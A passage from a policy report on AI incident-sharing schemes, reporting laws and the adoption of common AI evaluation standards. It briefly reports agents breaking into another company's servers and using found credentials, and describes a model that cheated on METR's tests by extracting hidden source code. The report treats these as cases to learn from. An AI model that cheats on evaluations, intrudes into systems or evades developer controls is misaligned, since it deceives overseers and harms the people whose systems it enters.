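| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The number of participants is a very poor measure of how much they shared. Between 2020 and 2021 the service lost half its participants, but the volume of indicators shared fell by only 18 per cent. The next year participation fell by 10 per cent, while volume fell by 92 per cent because one federal agency that had supplied about nine million indicators stopped sharing.

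The recovery in 2024 also came from one participant. A cybersecurity company joined in March and passed on data from its customers, supplying 89 per cent of the indicators in the collection open to all participants. If the company left, the volume could collapse again.

CISA, which runs the service, had increased membership in the early years without solving this problem. DHS OIG (2022) found that non-federal membership grew by 13 per cent over the period it reviewed, but the quality of the information improved little. DHS OIG (2020) had already recommended getting participants to share more.

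The inspector general blames much of the later decline on weak recruitment. CISA had no strategy for finding and keeping organisations that produce data, The Record reported in 2024. CISA attributed part of the fall in volume to the federal partner leaving, according to FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*. Better recruitment would probably have helped, but an organisation that can download everyone else's indicators for free has no obvious reason to share its own.

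The service costs about $1 million a month to run, which came to roughly $114,000 per participant in 2024. The participants that DHS OIG interviewed found it useful, but only 10 of the 135 it approached gave any feedback, and those 10 were probably among the most enthusiastic. The volume of information shared also doesn't measure how many attacks the service prevented, since it can include stale addresses that are of little use.

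### The 2015 law and its lapses

Participants also had legal protection under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) explains that the act shields companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share indicators of cyber threats with the government or one another. Participation in the indicator service still fell by 65 per cent between 2020 and 2024, although the law was in force throughout. Legal protection removes one reason not to share without rewarding anyone for sharing.

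The protection is also narrower than an AI developer would want. It covers sharing an indicator, but a company can still be sued over the incident itself. The Act would probably cover indicators from an AI agent's attack on another company's servers, but it might not cover information about an agent that filed a false form on a public website.

The Act expired at the end of September 2025. According to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026), it lapsed during that autumn's government shutdown and again early in 2026, before Congress extended it to 30 September and then to 11 December 2026. Business groups told Congress that the Treasury's new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, Gold Eagle, also depends on the Act.

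A longer extension of the cyber threat-sharing law has support in both parties, but Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, has blocked it. He wants it to ban the government from pressuring social media companies. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House has put an extension to 2035 in its annual defence bill, along with a legal definition of AI. The Senate had not begun debating its own version by early November. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks and utilities are among the industries asking Congress to keep the extension.

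Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that share cyber threat information, told Roll Call that he had not seen much change in sharing since the Act first expired. He thought the uncertainty had possibly discouraged new organisations from starting. This is one person's impression, but it makes sense because existing members already have agreements and know whom they trust. A network that still needs recruits to reach critical mass would suffer more than an established one from a law that Congress renews a few months at a time.

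Daniel also thinks the Act's definitions could cover much of what AI companies need to share, but that Congress should add AI-specific threats to them. One example is a distillation attack, in which somebody copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

### An impasse over AI incidents

Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in 2018. He expected companies and governments to build their own collections and exchange data with it. He writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) that this has not happened as he hoped and that the effort is probably at an impasse.

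He thinks companies hold back because an incident report documents a harm, and a plaintiff must prove harm to win damages. In March 2026, a US jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending. Lawyers at AI companies can expect courts to treat AI systems as products too.

Many companies therefore collect complaints, bug reports and model flaws without calling them incidents. McGregor advises them to have their own lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing liability. This could make a company's own products safer, but other companies would learn nothing. If the lawyers pass on only a requirement such as "agents must not use credentials they find", even the company's engineers may not learn why an agent used them.

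Governments have found it easier to collect reports of security flaws than reports of harmful products, because powerful companies have less reason to resist. McGregor therefore recommends starting with AI security incidents and expanding later. He cites H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US House in June 2026, which would define the kinds of incident and begin with voluntary reporting. The drawback is that safety incidents without a security breach, such as an agent giving dangerous medical advice, would have to wait.

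*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) gives some idea of how much experts value better sharing. It draws on interviews with senior specialists and a later workshop where 14 people from industry, government and civil society scored possible projects. Information and incident sharing came second for importance, behind a national strategy to deter attacks on AI companies.

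Seven more experts judged how difficult each project would be. Gekker and colleagues scored each project's cost-effectiveness by combining its importance, its difficulty and how much others were already doing, and sharing came sixth. An open library of security tools and guidance came first. The lower rank for sharing makes sense because it needs far more cooperation than the library, which is useful even if only one company consults it.

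With so few participants, a different group of experts could have changed the ranking. Several authors work for companies that sell AI security services, and they disclosed that some of the recommendations could expand their market. Their examples were mainly testing, auditing and standards, so this is a smaller concern for the ranking of incident sharing. The scores also measure how much the experts wanted a sharing system, not whether companies would send it reports.

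### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The most detailed current proposal is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which members of the Open Secure AI Alliance published on 4 August 2026. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) lists Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat among the draft's contributors. It cites NASA's system as a model and recommends that no single company or part of the industry control the findings.

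Joining would be voluntary, but members would have to report certain events. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes several, including an AI system entering someone else's computers without permission or exposing confidential information. Members would also report some near misses. A company could not excuse itself by saying that its agent believed it was in a simulation.

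| Deadline | What a member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Notify customers of a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Send a first confidential report to the exchange |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, where appropriate |
| 90 days | Report on what it has fixed |

Cybersecurity Dive reports the 72-hour limit and says that security, legal and investigative constraints could delay the 30-day report. Four business days leave little time for a full investigation or a cautious legal review. A member could send a short first report and fill in the details later, but the exchange would then need to check that the member followed up.

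Members would also have to keep evidence such as prompts, the agent's permissions and records of its actions. Justin Boitano of Nvidia compared the software that runs an agent to an aircraft's flight recorder. Good records would make it easier to find out why an agent misbehaved, which would help both the exchange and a plaintiff.

SAFE offers no formal legal protection to members that disclose incidents. Julien Soriano of Nvidia told Axios that the company had met "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. But a company can welcome a draft without committing to disclose anything, and the companies with the most sensitive incidents were not members. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had still not joined a week after the Alliance's launch, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

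This had not changed by October, and Meta was not a member either. Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reports that the Linux Foundation now runs the Alliance and was vetting hundreds of other applicants. When a questioner doubted that rivals would share information, Mark Weatherford of Nvidia pointed to the number of participants. The indicator service shows why that number is weak evidence. A hundred companies that use AI agents could usefully report failures in everyday work, but they cannot report what happens inside a frontier developer's tests.

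In September, the website of the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* campaign still listed SAFE as a request for comments, so the organisers have time to add a reward for reporting and seek legal protection. They could also reach an agreement with the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the missing companies.

### Paying for reports

A funder could pay for useful reports instead of paying for membership. In the ten-developer example, $800,000 per report would cover the author's cost, so 50 reports a year would cost the funder $40 million and give the members $90 million of value. The funder would have to pay the $40 million every year.

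As the Dutch and Swedish domain discounts suggest, a flat payment would attract trivial reports. At $800,000 per report, a developer would make $750,000 by describing a trivial failure at a cost of $50,000, but would lose money on a six-month investigation that cost $3 million. The funder could pay part on submission and the rest if an independent analyst finds that other members changed a test or safeguard because of the report. The analyst should be independent because members could agree to praise one another's work.

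Small payments could work well for outside researchers. Longpre and Appel recommend flaw bounties, in which a developer pays people who find and report problems. A few thousand dollars can matter to a graduate student, who does not usually face a lawsuit from the developer's customers. Longpre and Appel also suggest legal language that developers could adopt to protect good-faith research.

Paying developers is a poor way to get them to report the most serious incidents. If a report adds a 5 per cent chance of losing a $100 million lawsuit, its expected cost rises from $800,000 to $5.8 million, more than three times its value to the other members. A funder might still pay that much if the lesson could prevent a disaster for outsiders, but reducing the legal risk would usually be cheaper.

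### Giving more to those who report

An exchange can also reward contributors with access. Suppose a member that files one of its five reports can read one-fifth of everyone else's, and a member that files all five can read everything. If the other nine members report in full, each report a member files costs it $800,000 and unlocks reports worth $1.8 million. The member therefore files all five, and no funder has to pay.

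An incident-sharing system only works once enough developers report. Each report creates $200,000 of value for every other member that contributes in full, so filing is worthwhile when at least five others do. If only three do, a report creates $600,000 of value and the member stops filing, which gives the next member even less reason to file. A guarantee or a payment to the first contributors can solve this coordination problem.

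The rule requires fewer contributors when reporting costs less. In the table, a neutral analyst saves each author $300,000 by writing the report from the raw logs and handling the follow-up. Legal protection removes the $300,000 cost of legal review.

| Help for the author | Cost per report | Other contributors needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | $800,000 | 5 |
| Neutral analyst | $500,000 | 3 |
| Legal protection | $500,000 | 3 |
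| Both | $200,000 | 2 |

Strictly tying access to the number of reports a developer submits would be unfair to careful developers with few incidents, and it would encourage others to split one event into several reports. The exchange could instead grant full access to any member that reports everything it finds, even if it finds nothing, and lets the analyst inspect a sample of its logs. Urgent warnings should go to everyone, because a company that has never contributed can still run an agent that attacks a hospital.

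### A neutral analyst and legal protection

Besides saving staff time, a funded analyst with no products to sell may find that members accept its edits and share details with it that they would not show a competitor. Accascina argues that NASA works well in this role because it is public and has neither enforcement powers nor a commercial interest. The draft of SAFE would admit governments only as observers and gives no public body NASA's role. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which does not regulate developers, is one candidate, but it would need more staff.

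Raw logs from ten developers would also attract hackers. The analyst could reduce this risk by working on each developer's computers and taking away only the edited report, as long as the developer cannot choose which logs the analyst sees.

An analyst cannot make developers report incidents. In the example, even with the analyst's help, filing a report costs a developer $500,000 and brings no benefit to that developer unless access or some other benefit depends on reporting.

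Legal protection can take several forms. The 2015 Act protects sharing itself, and the FAA's waiver protects the reporter from a penalty. In medicine, the US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 allows hospitals to send analyses of medical errors to approved organisations. Plaintiffs generally cannot obtain those analyses for a lawsuit, though they can still obtain the patient's medical records.

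Something similar would fit an AI exchange fairly well. An injured person could still obtain the agent's logs and question the engineers, but could not use the developer's explanation to the other members against the developer. The developer would therefore lose less by being candid. Courts would have to stop companies from hiding ordinary business records by attaching them to a report.

Full immunity for the incident itself would be much harder to justify. It would deny compensation to people an AI system had harmed, and companies would have less reason to prevent incidents if they could avoid the legal consequences by reporting them. Flores doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies even the limited immunity pilots receive after the summer's disclosures. A government could instead reduce regulatory fines for prompt reports of unintended failures without restricting private lawsuits.

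### What the law already requires

Governments can also order developers to report. California and the European Union already do so, and New York will from 1 January 2027.

| Place | Events covered | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures or kills someone | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
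| New York | Safety incidents at large frontier developers | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| European Union | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | Without undue delay; a voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

California also requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around the developer's controls, even if no one is injured or killed, when this clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe. But as McGregor notes, the Californian and European reporting duties cover only the most serious cases. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without meeting California's threshold, so the expired password in the earlier example would certainly not meet it.

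These reports also go to officials rather than to other developers. Starting in 2027, California's office must publish an anonymized yearly summary. A summary could show that several companies had lost control of agents, but an engineer would need much more detail to prevent the next case.

### Whether a duty makes reports less candid

A duty to report incidents removes the advantage of staying silent while competitors disclose, and it reaches companies that would never join a voluntary exchange. Supporters argue that it guarantees participation, but a government can enforce the duty only if it can learn about incidents that a company failed to report.

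California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a violation. If a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that anyone will discover an unreported incident, the expected fine is at most $100,000, whereas filing a report costs $800,000 in the ten-developer example. Being caught would also damage the developer's reputation. Fines can be much larger in the EU, where the maximum is 3 per cent of worldwide revenue, or $300 million for a company with $10 billion in revenue.

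California's deadline for reporting an incident starts when the developer discovers it. A company that searches its logs less will discover fewer incidents, so a reporting requirement works poorly unless companies are also required to look for them. California's law also protects employees who speak out, which makes concealment riskier.

Critics of a legal duty to report incidents argue that lawyers will write the reports and include only what the law demands. The FAA's first attempt at incident reporting partly supports this concern, because pilots distrusted the regulator even when it promised leniency. If a duty triples the number of reports but each contains a third as much useful information, readers will have to read three times as many reports to learn the same amount.

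Danish air traffic control shows that a duty to report need not have this effect. In 2001 Denmark required controllers to report incidents, gave them immunity if they did so promptly, and made it an offence to reveal who had reported. Reports rose from about 15 in the previous year to more than 900 in the first year of the new system. Denmark made all these changes together, so we cannot tell how much of the increase came from the duty. Individual controllers also had less to lose than a company facing thousands of plaintiffs. Still, the case suggests that candour depends more on how officials use reports than on whether reporting is compulsory.

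### Combining a duty with a confidential exchange

US aviation already divides incident reporting between two systems. Aircraft operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents and certain serious incidents, while NASA collects voluntary reports of less serious events. Investigators can demand evidence after a crash, and a pilot who misheard an instruction can explain what happened without becoming part of a legal case.

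AI developers could report severe incidents to a government and send near misses to a confidential exchange. The two systems would need a clear boundary, or lawyers would advise companies to treat every doubtful case as a near miss, which requires less disclosure. The exchange's analyst could tell a company when an event appears to meet the legal threshold, and the company would then have a short period to notify the authorities without a penalty for lateness.

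Accascina suggests keeping the reports confidential and publishing the lessons. The company involved could correct mistakes and point out specific risks, but it would not have the final say on publication. He would allow exceptions only if they were narrow, reviewable and temporary. Publishing the lessons helps the developers of open models and others outside the exchange, but it also means that access to them can't serve as a reward for reporting. An exchange could give contributors the detailed reports immediately and publish the general lessons a few months later, with no delay for urgent warnings.

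A law could also require frontier developers to join an approved exchange and let an auditor check their logs for unreported events, without requiring them to send every near miss to a regulator. This would address free riding because each developer would know that its competitors had to report as well. It would be much more intrusive than the present laws, and a legislature would have to decide which exchange to approve. The legislature could first use a voluntary period to learn which reports members use, though a long membership list would not be evidence that companies are sharing.

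## Getting a common evaluation standard adopted

Evaluators can run the same model on the same tasks and still report very different results. In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, tried to measure the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured in hours of work for a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

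| How METR treats a cheating attempt | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards it | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR considers none of these figures robust. But if one tester counted cheating as failure and another as success, their readers could easily conclude that one model was more than 20 times as capable as a similar one. A developer free to choose the rule could quote the high figure to customers and the low one to a regulator. A common rule would prevent this, but testers would also have to agree on how to look for cheating, because undetected cheating counts as success under any rule.

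*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites an older model, LLaMA 65B, that scored 63.7 on a well-known multiple-choice exam in one report and 48.8 in another. The testers had used different software.

### Which parts to standardise

An evaluation standard can cover five layers, and wide use adds much more value to some of them than to others.

| Layer | What it settles | Value to a lone user | What wide use adds |
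|---|---|---|---|
| Test software | How to run a model through tasks and record the results | High | Testers can exchange tests |
| Tasks | What the model has to do | High | Comparable scores, but also more chance that models train on the answers |
| Scoring rules | What counts as success | Low | Scores from different testers mean the same thing |
| Reporting format | What every result must state | Low | Anyone can combine and check results |
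| Evaluator qualifications | Who may run the test | None until somebody recognises them | Buyers and regulators can rely on testers they don't know |

Scoring rules and reporting formats gain the most from wide use. Batzner and colleagues give the example of perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. One model's predictions gave a perplexity of 5.47 when calculated per token (a word or part of a word) and 8.79 when the same predictions were scored per word. Both figures are correct, but readers cannot compare scores labeled only "perplexity".

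Evaluators should not standardise everything, however. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends that testers always score answers in the same way but sometimes vary the prompts. A prompt that suits one model may suit another badly, and a test of the most a model can do should use whichever prompt gets the best performance from it.

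Tasks gain less from wide use because a popular test is more likely to end up in a model's training data. In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a programme that keeps its test data hidden from developers, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes. The programme begins with models that process both images and text. Hidden tasks stay useful for longer, but other testers can't inspect them or run them independently.

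Qualifications matter partly because testers depend on the companies they test. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its findings. It did not change its conclusions as a result, but OpenAI had the legal right to block any that relied on confidential information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators, so that developers would no longer choose who assesses them.

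### Staying too long and switching too soon

Suppose ten developers all use test A, and a better test B appears. On its own, test A is worth $2 million a year to a developer, and test B is worth $4 million. A developer also gains $1 million a year for every other developer that uses the same test, because the two can compare results. Switching costs the equivalent of $1 million a year.

| Other developers already using B | A developer nets if it stays with A | It nets if it switches to B |
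|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 3 |
| 4 | 7 | 7 |
| 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 9 | 2 | 12 |

All ten developers would gain 1 by switching together, but the first to switch alone would lose 8. A developer gains by switching only if at least five others have already switched. Economists call this excess inertia, meaning that users stay with an old standard when they would be better off with a new one.

Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, showed that excess inertia depends on what firms know about one another. As with the incident exchange, firms that choose in turn and know one another's preferences all switch whenever all of them would gain. When firms are uncertain, each may be willing to follow a switch but not to start one, so none of them switches. Talking can solve this, even without binding commitments. But if some firms prefer the old standard,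 talking can make the inertia worse, because an objection may discourage a firm that would otherwise have switched first.

Meetings between evaluators help get a common standard adopted. In December 2025 members of the International Network met industry representatives in San Diego, and by February they had a preliminary consensus on automated testing, according to NIST (2026). NIST also said that the United States would keep advocating for its own interests in these talks, so the members' preferences may not match perfectly.

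Users can also switch too soon. Suppose three of the ten developers have years of results on test A, so switching costs them 6 instead of 1. The other seven switch to B because they expect the three to follow. The three do follow, because each would otherwise be left with only two others on A. The seven gain 1 each, but the three lose 4 each, so the group loses 5. Farrell and Saloner (1986) called this excess momentum in *Installed Base and Compatibility*. Those who switch first do not consider the loss to the users they leave behind.

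The same paper showed that announcing a product in advance can change which standard wins, because some users wait for it instead of adopting the old one. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could have this effect. An evaluator that expects the Authority to publish scoring rules next year has a reason not to adopt anyone else's now.

### When somebody owns the standard

*Technology Adoption in the Presence of Network Externalities*, by Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro (1986), examined how sponsors affect which of two competing technologies wins. A sponsor is an owner willing to lose money on early users to win later ones. If neither technology has a sponsor, the one that is better today tends to win. If only one has a sponsor, it may win even if it is worse. If both do, the one that will be better in the future has the advantage, because its owner has more to gain from winning early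 users.

Suppose that in the example no developer has chosen a test yet. With a divide-and-conquer subsidy, the owner of test A could pay the first developer 11 to choose A even if all the others chose B, the second 9, and so on down to 1 for the sixth, or 36 in total. Once everyone used A, a developer that was the only one to leave would drop from 11 to 3, so the owner could charge each developer up to 8 a year and recover the 36 within six months. Every developer would have been better off with B, but there was nobody to fund B's launch.

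A funder that backed B in the same way would need only 16, because people need less persuasion to adopt a better test. A public body could also remove the danger of an owner raising the price later by insisting that nobody own the standard and that anyone be free to use and modify the test. However, nobody would then have a commercial reason to promote it.

### How serious is lock-in?

The economic historian Paul David made lock-in famous with *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). He argued that the QWERTY keyboard layout became standard through historical accidents, and that typists and employers kept using it even though the Dvorak layout was faster.

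W. Brian Arthur (1989) put the argument in mathematical form in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. Suppose that evaluators choose between two tests one at a time, in random order. Half of them value test A 3 points more than test B, the other half value B 3 points more than A, and each earlier user of a test adds 1 point to its value. Once one test leads by four users, even evaluators who prefer the other choose the leader. Its lead then keeps growing, so the outcome depends on the order in which the early evaluators happened to choose.

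Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that the evidence for Dvorak was poor. Much of it came from a US Navy study in which August Dvorak appears to have been involved. In a more careful government experiment in 1956, typists who retrained on Dvorak improved less than typists who spent the same time practising on QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis also pointed out that somebody can usually profit by helping users switch to a better standard. For example, a maker of Dvorak machines could have offered free training.

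They later argued that a standard that turns out badly is evidence of a mistake only if people could have known better at the time, or could still gain by switching after paying all the costs. This is a useful check on claims that evaluators are stuck with an inferior test. The example of tests A and B passes it, because all ten developers would gain even after paying to switch. But no one can profit from moving users to a free public standard the way a keyboard maker could profit from moving them to a new keyboard.

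Evaluators do change their software. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* explains why the evaluator Apollo Research replaced its own test software with Inspect, which AISI provides free. Apollo had run tens of thousands of samples on its own system and expected migration to take weeks. It also worried about losing control over design and waiting longer for new features, but it switched after a three-month trial. Switching took modest effort, so lock-in is probably a minor danger for software. The danger could be greater for scoring rules, because changing them makes years of earlier results hard to compare with new ones.

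### Comparing tests before choosing one

Robin Cowan's *Tortoises and Hares* (1991) gives a general argument for funding a variety of technologies. Nobody knows at first which of several new technologies is best, and each use provides information. An adopter considers only its own benefit, so it picks whichever looks best today, even though trying another would also teach everyone else something. A central funder would experiment for longer, but it would eventually stop too, and it might settle on the wrong technology.

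For example, suppose test A is worth 4 a year to each of ten developers. Test B is new and equally likely to be worth 1 or 6, which averages 3.5, so each developer chooses A. A trial to find out B's true value costs 5. If B is worth 6, switching to it gains each developer 2 a year, or 20 for all ten. Because the chance of this is one half, the expected gain from the trial is 10 a year for the group but only 1 for each developer, so no developer would pay for the trial alone.

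The trial is less attractive if the test won't last. AI models often outgrow a test within about a year. When researchers published GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, in November 2023, GPT-4 answered 39 per cent of them correctly. In September 2024, OpenAI reported that its o1 model had beaten experts with doctorates on a selection of the questions. If tests A and B will both be useful for one year and the trial takes six months, the expected gain falls to 5, which only just covers the cost. But if the trial compares two reporting formats that will last five years, the expected gain is 45.

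Funders should spend longer comparing formats and scoring rules than individual sets of tasks. It makes sense to fund several sets of tasks at once and replace them regularly. Testers can keep results comparable by carrying some old tasks into each new set, as exam boards do. Batzner and colleagues use a statistical method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

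Scoring rules also need revision, though less often. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models have become more likely to recognise a test and to exploit loopholes in it. A scoring rule written a few years ago may not cover this kind of cheating.

In *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), who maintain a collection of tests that run on Inspect, give another reason to preserve some variety. If everyone uses one collection, an error in it spreads to every tester, and everyone may miss a capability it doesn't cover.

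### What evaluators use now

Inspect has the best evidence of actual use. AISI, which released it in May 2024, says more than 240 people have contributed to the software and a companion collection offers over 200 ready-made tests. The number of contributors doesn't measure use, and AISI has an interest in presenting its product well. But METR has built its testing platform on Inspect, and Apollo builds all its new tests on it. Researchers outside these organizations also use it. *BenchMarker* (2026), a tool for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, runs on Inspect. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) used Inspect to test agents but relied mainly on a rival system, OpenCompass.

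Inspect spread without subsidies to its users, probably because it is useful to a tester even if nobody else adopts it. Apollo expected the benefits to grow if others adopted Inspect too, but it also wanted features it would otherwise have had to build. But sharing software has not produced common scoring rules. METR relies on Inspect and still had three possible results for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST, tests models and writes guidance for other testers. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that by May the Center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and had signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These figures show only that developers cooperate with the Center. There is also some evidence that others follow its methods, since the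 International Network built its own guidance on NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which the Center published for comment in January 2026.

In November the Center began consulting on a second kind of test, the uplift study, through NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). An uplift study measures how much better people do a task with an AI system than without one. The International Network's guidance leaves out uplift studies, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and most of the special problems of testing agents, so the tests most relevant to severe risks still lack agreed international rules.

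The White House also has a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, which it finalised in August 2026 without disclosing the document or the metrics, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). Secrecy may be sensible for tests of whether models can help with weapons, but other evaluators can't adopt unpublished scoring rules.

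MLCommons, a non-profit consortium, has already established one successful standard, the MLPerf tests that chip makers use to compare the speed of their hardware. In December 2024 it launched AILuminate, which checks how a chatbot responds to 12 kinds of hazardous request and keeps about 12,000 of its prompts hidden. AILuminate gives each system one of five grades, which suits buyers who don't want to interpret a score. Makers of fast chips want to publish their MLPerf results because speed helps sell chips, but a developer with a mediocre safety grade has no such reason to publish it. Buyers also learn little from a grade until most competing products have one.

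In the European Union, a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the matching part of the law, which gives it a strong reason to adopt the standard. In May 2023 the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the AI Act by the end of April 2025. They missed the deadline, and the EU later postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. The delay left companies without a standard to adopt, but a rushed one could have locked in poor methods. A process that takes more than two years is too slow to choose evaluation tasks that models outgrow within a year, but it can set requirements for scoring and documentation that still apply when the tasks change.

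Governments have paid for some of this work:

| Country | Programme | Public money |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AISI's forerunner, announced in 2023 | £100 million |
| United Kingdom | AI Assurance Innovation Fund, announced in 2025 | £11 million |
| United States | Forerunner of the Center, 2024 budget | Up to $10 million |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, opened in 2022 and now the country's AI safety institute | S$50 million |

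Most of this money pays for research and for governments' own testing, not for adoption by others. The British assurance fund comes closer to supporting adoption, because it aims to help companies develop new ways of checking AI systems. If retraining an evaluator costs $3 million, as in the loan example, the whole fund would retrain about five. It could achieve more by paying for things every evaluator needs, such as a shared scoring guide with worked examples.

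### Real use and nominal compliance

Organisations can formally adopt a standard without changing how they test or how they use the results. Each way of promoting a standard has its own version of this problem.

| Lever | Sign of real use | Sign of nominal compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Free tools | Testers retire their own software | Many downloads, few published results |
| Paid pilots | Participants keep testing after the money ends | A final report and nothing more |
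| Translation between formats | Researchers reanalyse the converted results | Records with the important fields blank |
| Conditions set by funders and publishers | Outsiders repeat a test and get the same answer | A completed checklist |
| Procurement rules | Buyers reject products because of results | A certificate that nobody reads |
| Audit duties | Auditors run tests, and some companies fail | A report that the company followed its own policy |

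Free tools do well by this measure because nobody has a reason to pretend to use them, but someone has to pay for their upkeep. Abbas and colleagues check that each new test in their collection gives results within 5 per cent of the original. Mismatches are common because the original authors often leave out details such as the exact model settings. To save money, volunteers sometimes check only a tenth or a fifth of the questions. AISI funded this maintenance, which is less visible than a launch but necessary for testers to trust the results.

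Singapore's 2025 Global AI Assurance Pilot matched 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testers. Pilots like this give testers experience and customers, and show which methods work on real products. But participants volunteer, and a company may behave differently when it has to pay for its own tests. A funder could hold back some of the money until the company pays for a second round of tests.

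Translating results into a common format lets evaluators keep their own systems. *Every Eval Ever* defines such a format and provides converters for three widely used test frameworks, including Inspect. By May 2026 the project had gathered results for more than 22,000 models from 31 formats. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning these tests would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

A good converter can also prevent both problems that Farrell and Saloner described. In the example of tests A and B, suppose a converter preserves nine-tenths of the value of comparing results across the two tests. A developer that switches to B alone then nets 11.1 instead of 3, slightly more than the 11 it gets by staying, so it doesn't need assurance that the others will switch too. The three developers with high switching costs can stay on A and lose only 0.7 each, while the seven that switch gain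 0.7 each. The group gains 2.8 instead of losing 5.

But a converter can't supply information that the tester never recorded. On average across the 31 formats, only 23 per cent of records include the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are. A converter also couldn't correct a time horizon of 270 hours to 11.3 hours unless the tester had noted which successes involved cheating. *Every Eval Ever* accepts incomplete records, which helps it grow but lets contributors omit the most important details. Its maintainers acknowledge that its value depends on broad adoption.

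*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a code of eight principles for safety research, including independent checks of major claims. A laboratory that is the only one to follow the code takes on extra work while its competitors move faster, so Navaie suggests introducing it in stages. Conferences and journals would first require evidence, such as test materials and outside checks, before accepting important safety claims. Funders would set aside 5 to 10 per cent of their safety research budgets for teams that try to refute such claims. Regulators and public buyers would then build on the same requirements.

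Navaie calls the obstacle a coordination failure, but some of it looks more like free riding or private cost, which is a reason to prefer requirements to assurances. The proposal is also untested. None of the ten alignment papers in a pilot sample reported an independent check of its central claim, but the sample is very small and Navaie coded it alone.

Medical research shows the power and limits of conditions set by publishers. In 2005 leading medical journals began to refuse clinical trials that had not been registered in advance. The number of trials on the main US register rose by 73 per cent between May and October that year. But Mathieu and colleagues (2009) found that fewer than half of the 323 published trials they examined had been registered adequately, and that almost a third of the adequately registered trials reported a different main outcome from the one registered. To address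 this kind of superficial compliance, Navaie proposes checking papers at random and choosing by lottery which claims an outside team must verify. Publishers have less influence over frontier developers, which can post test results on their own websites.

Public buyers have more influence. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reports that the agency that handles much US government purchasing is working with the Center on guidelines and checklists for testing AI before agencies use it. The purchasing agency has also drafted a contract clause that would give the government the right to evaluate what it buys. The tests would cover safety and truthfulness, but also "unsolicited ideological content". The same draft would require suppliers to allow any lawful government use. Some developers could reject the technical standard along with the political conditions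 if the two are bundled.

An earlier US procurement rule failed in a different way. From 1990, federal agencies had to specify a set of networking standards called OSI when they bought computer networks. Many bought equipment that supported OSI but ran the internet's protocols on it, because everyone else used them. The government dropped the requirement in 1995. A rule requiring suppliers to hold a test certificate could fail the same way, unless agencies have to explain how the test results affected their choice.

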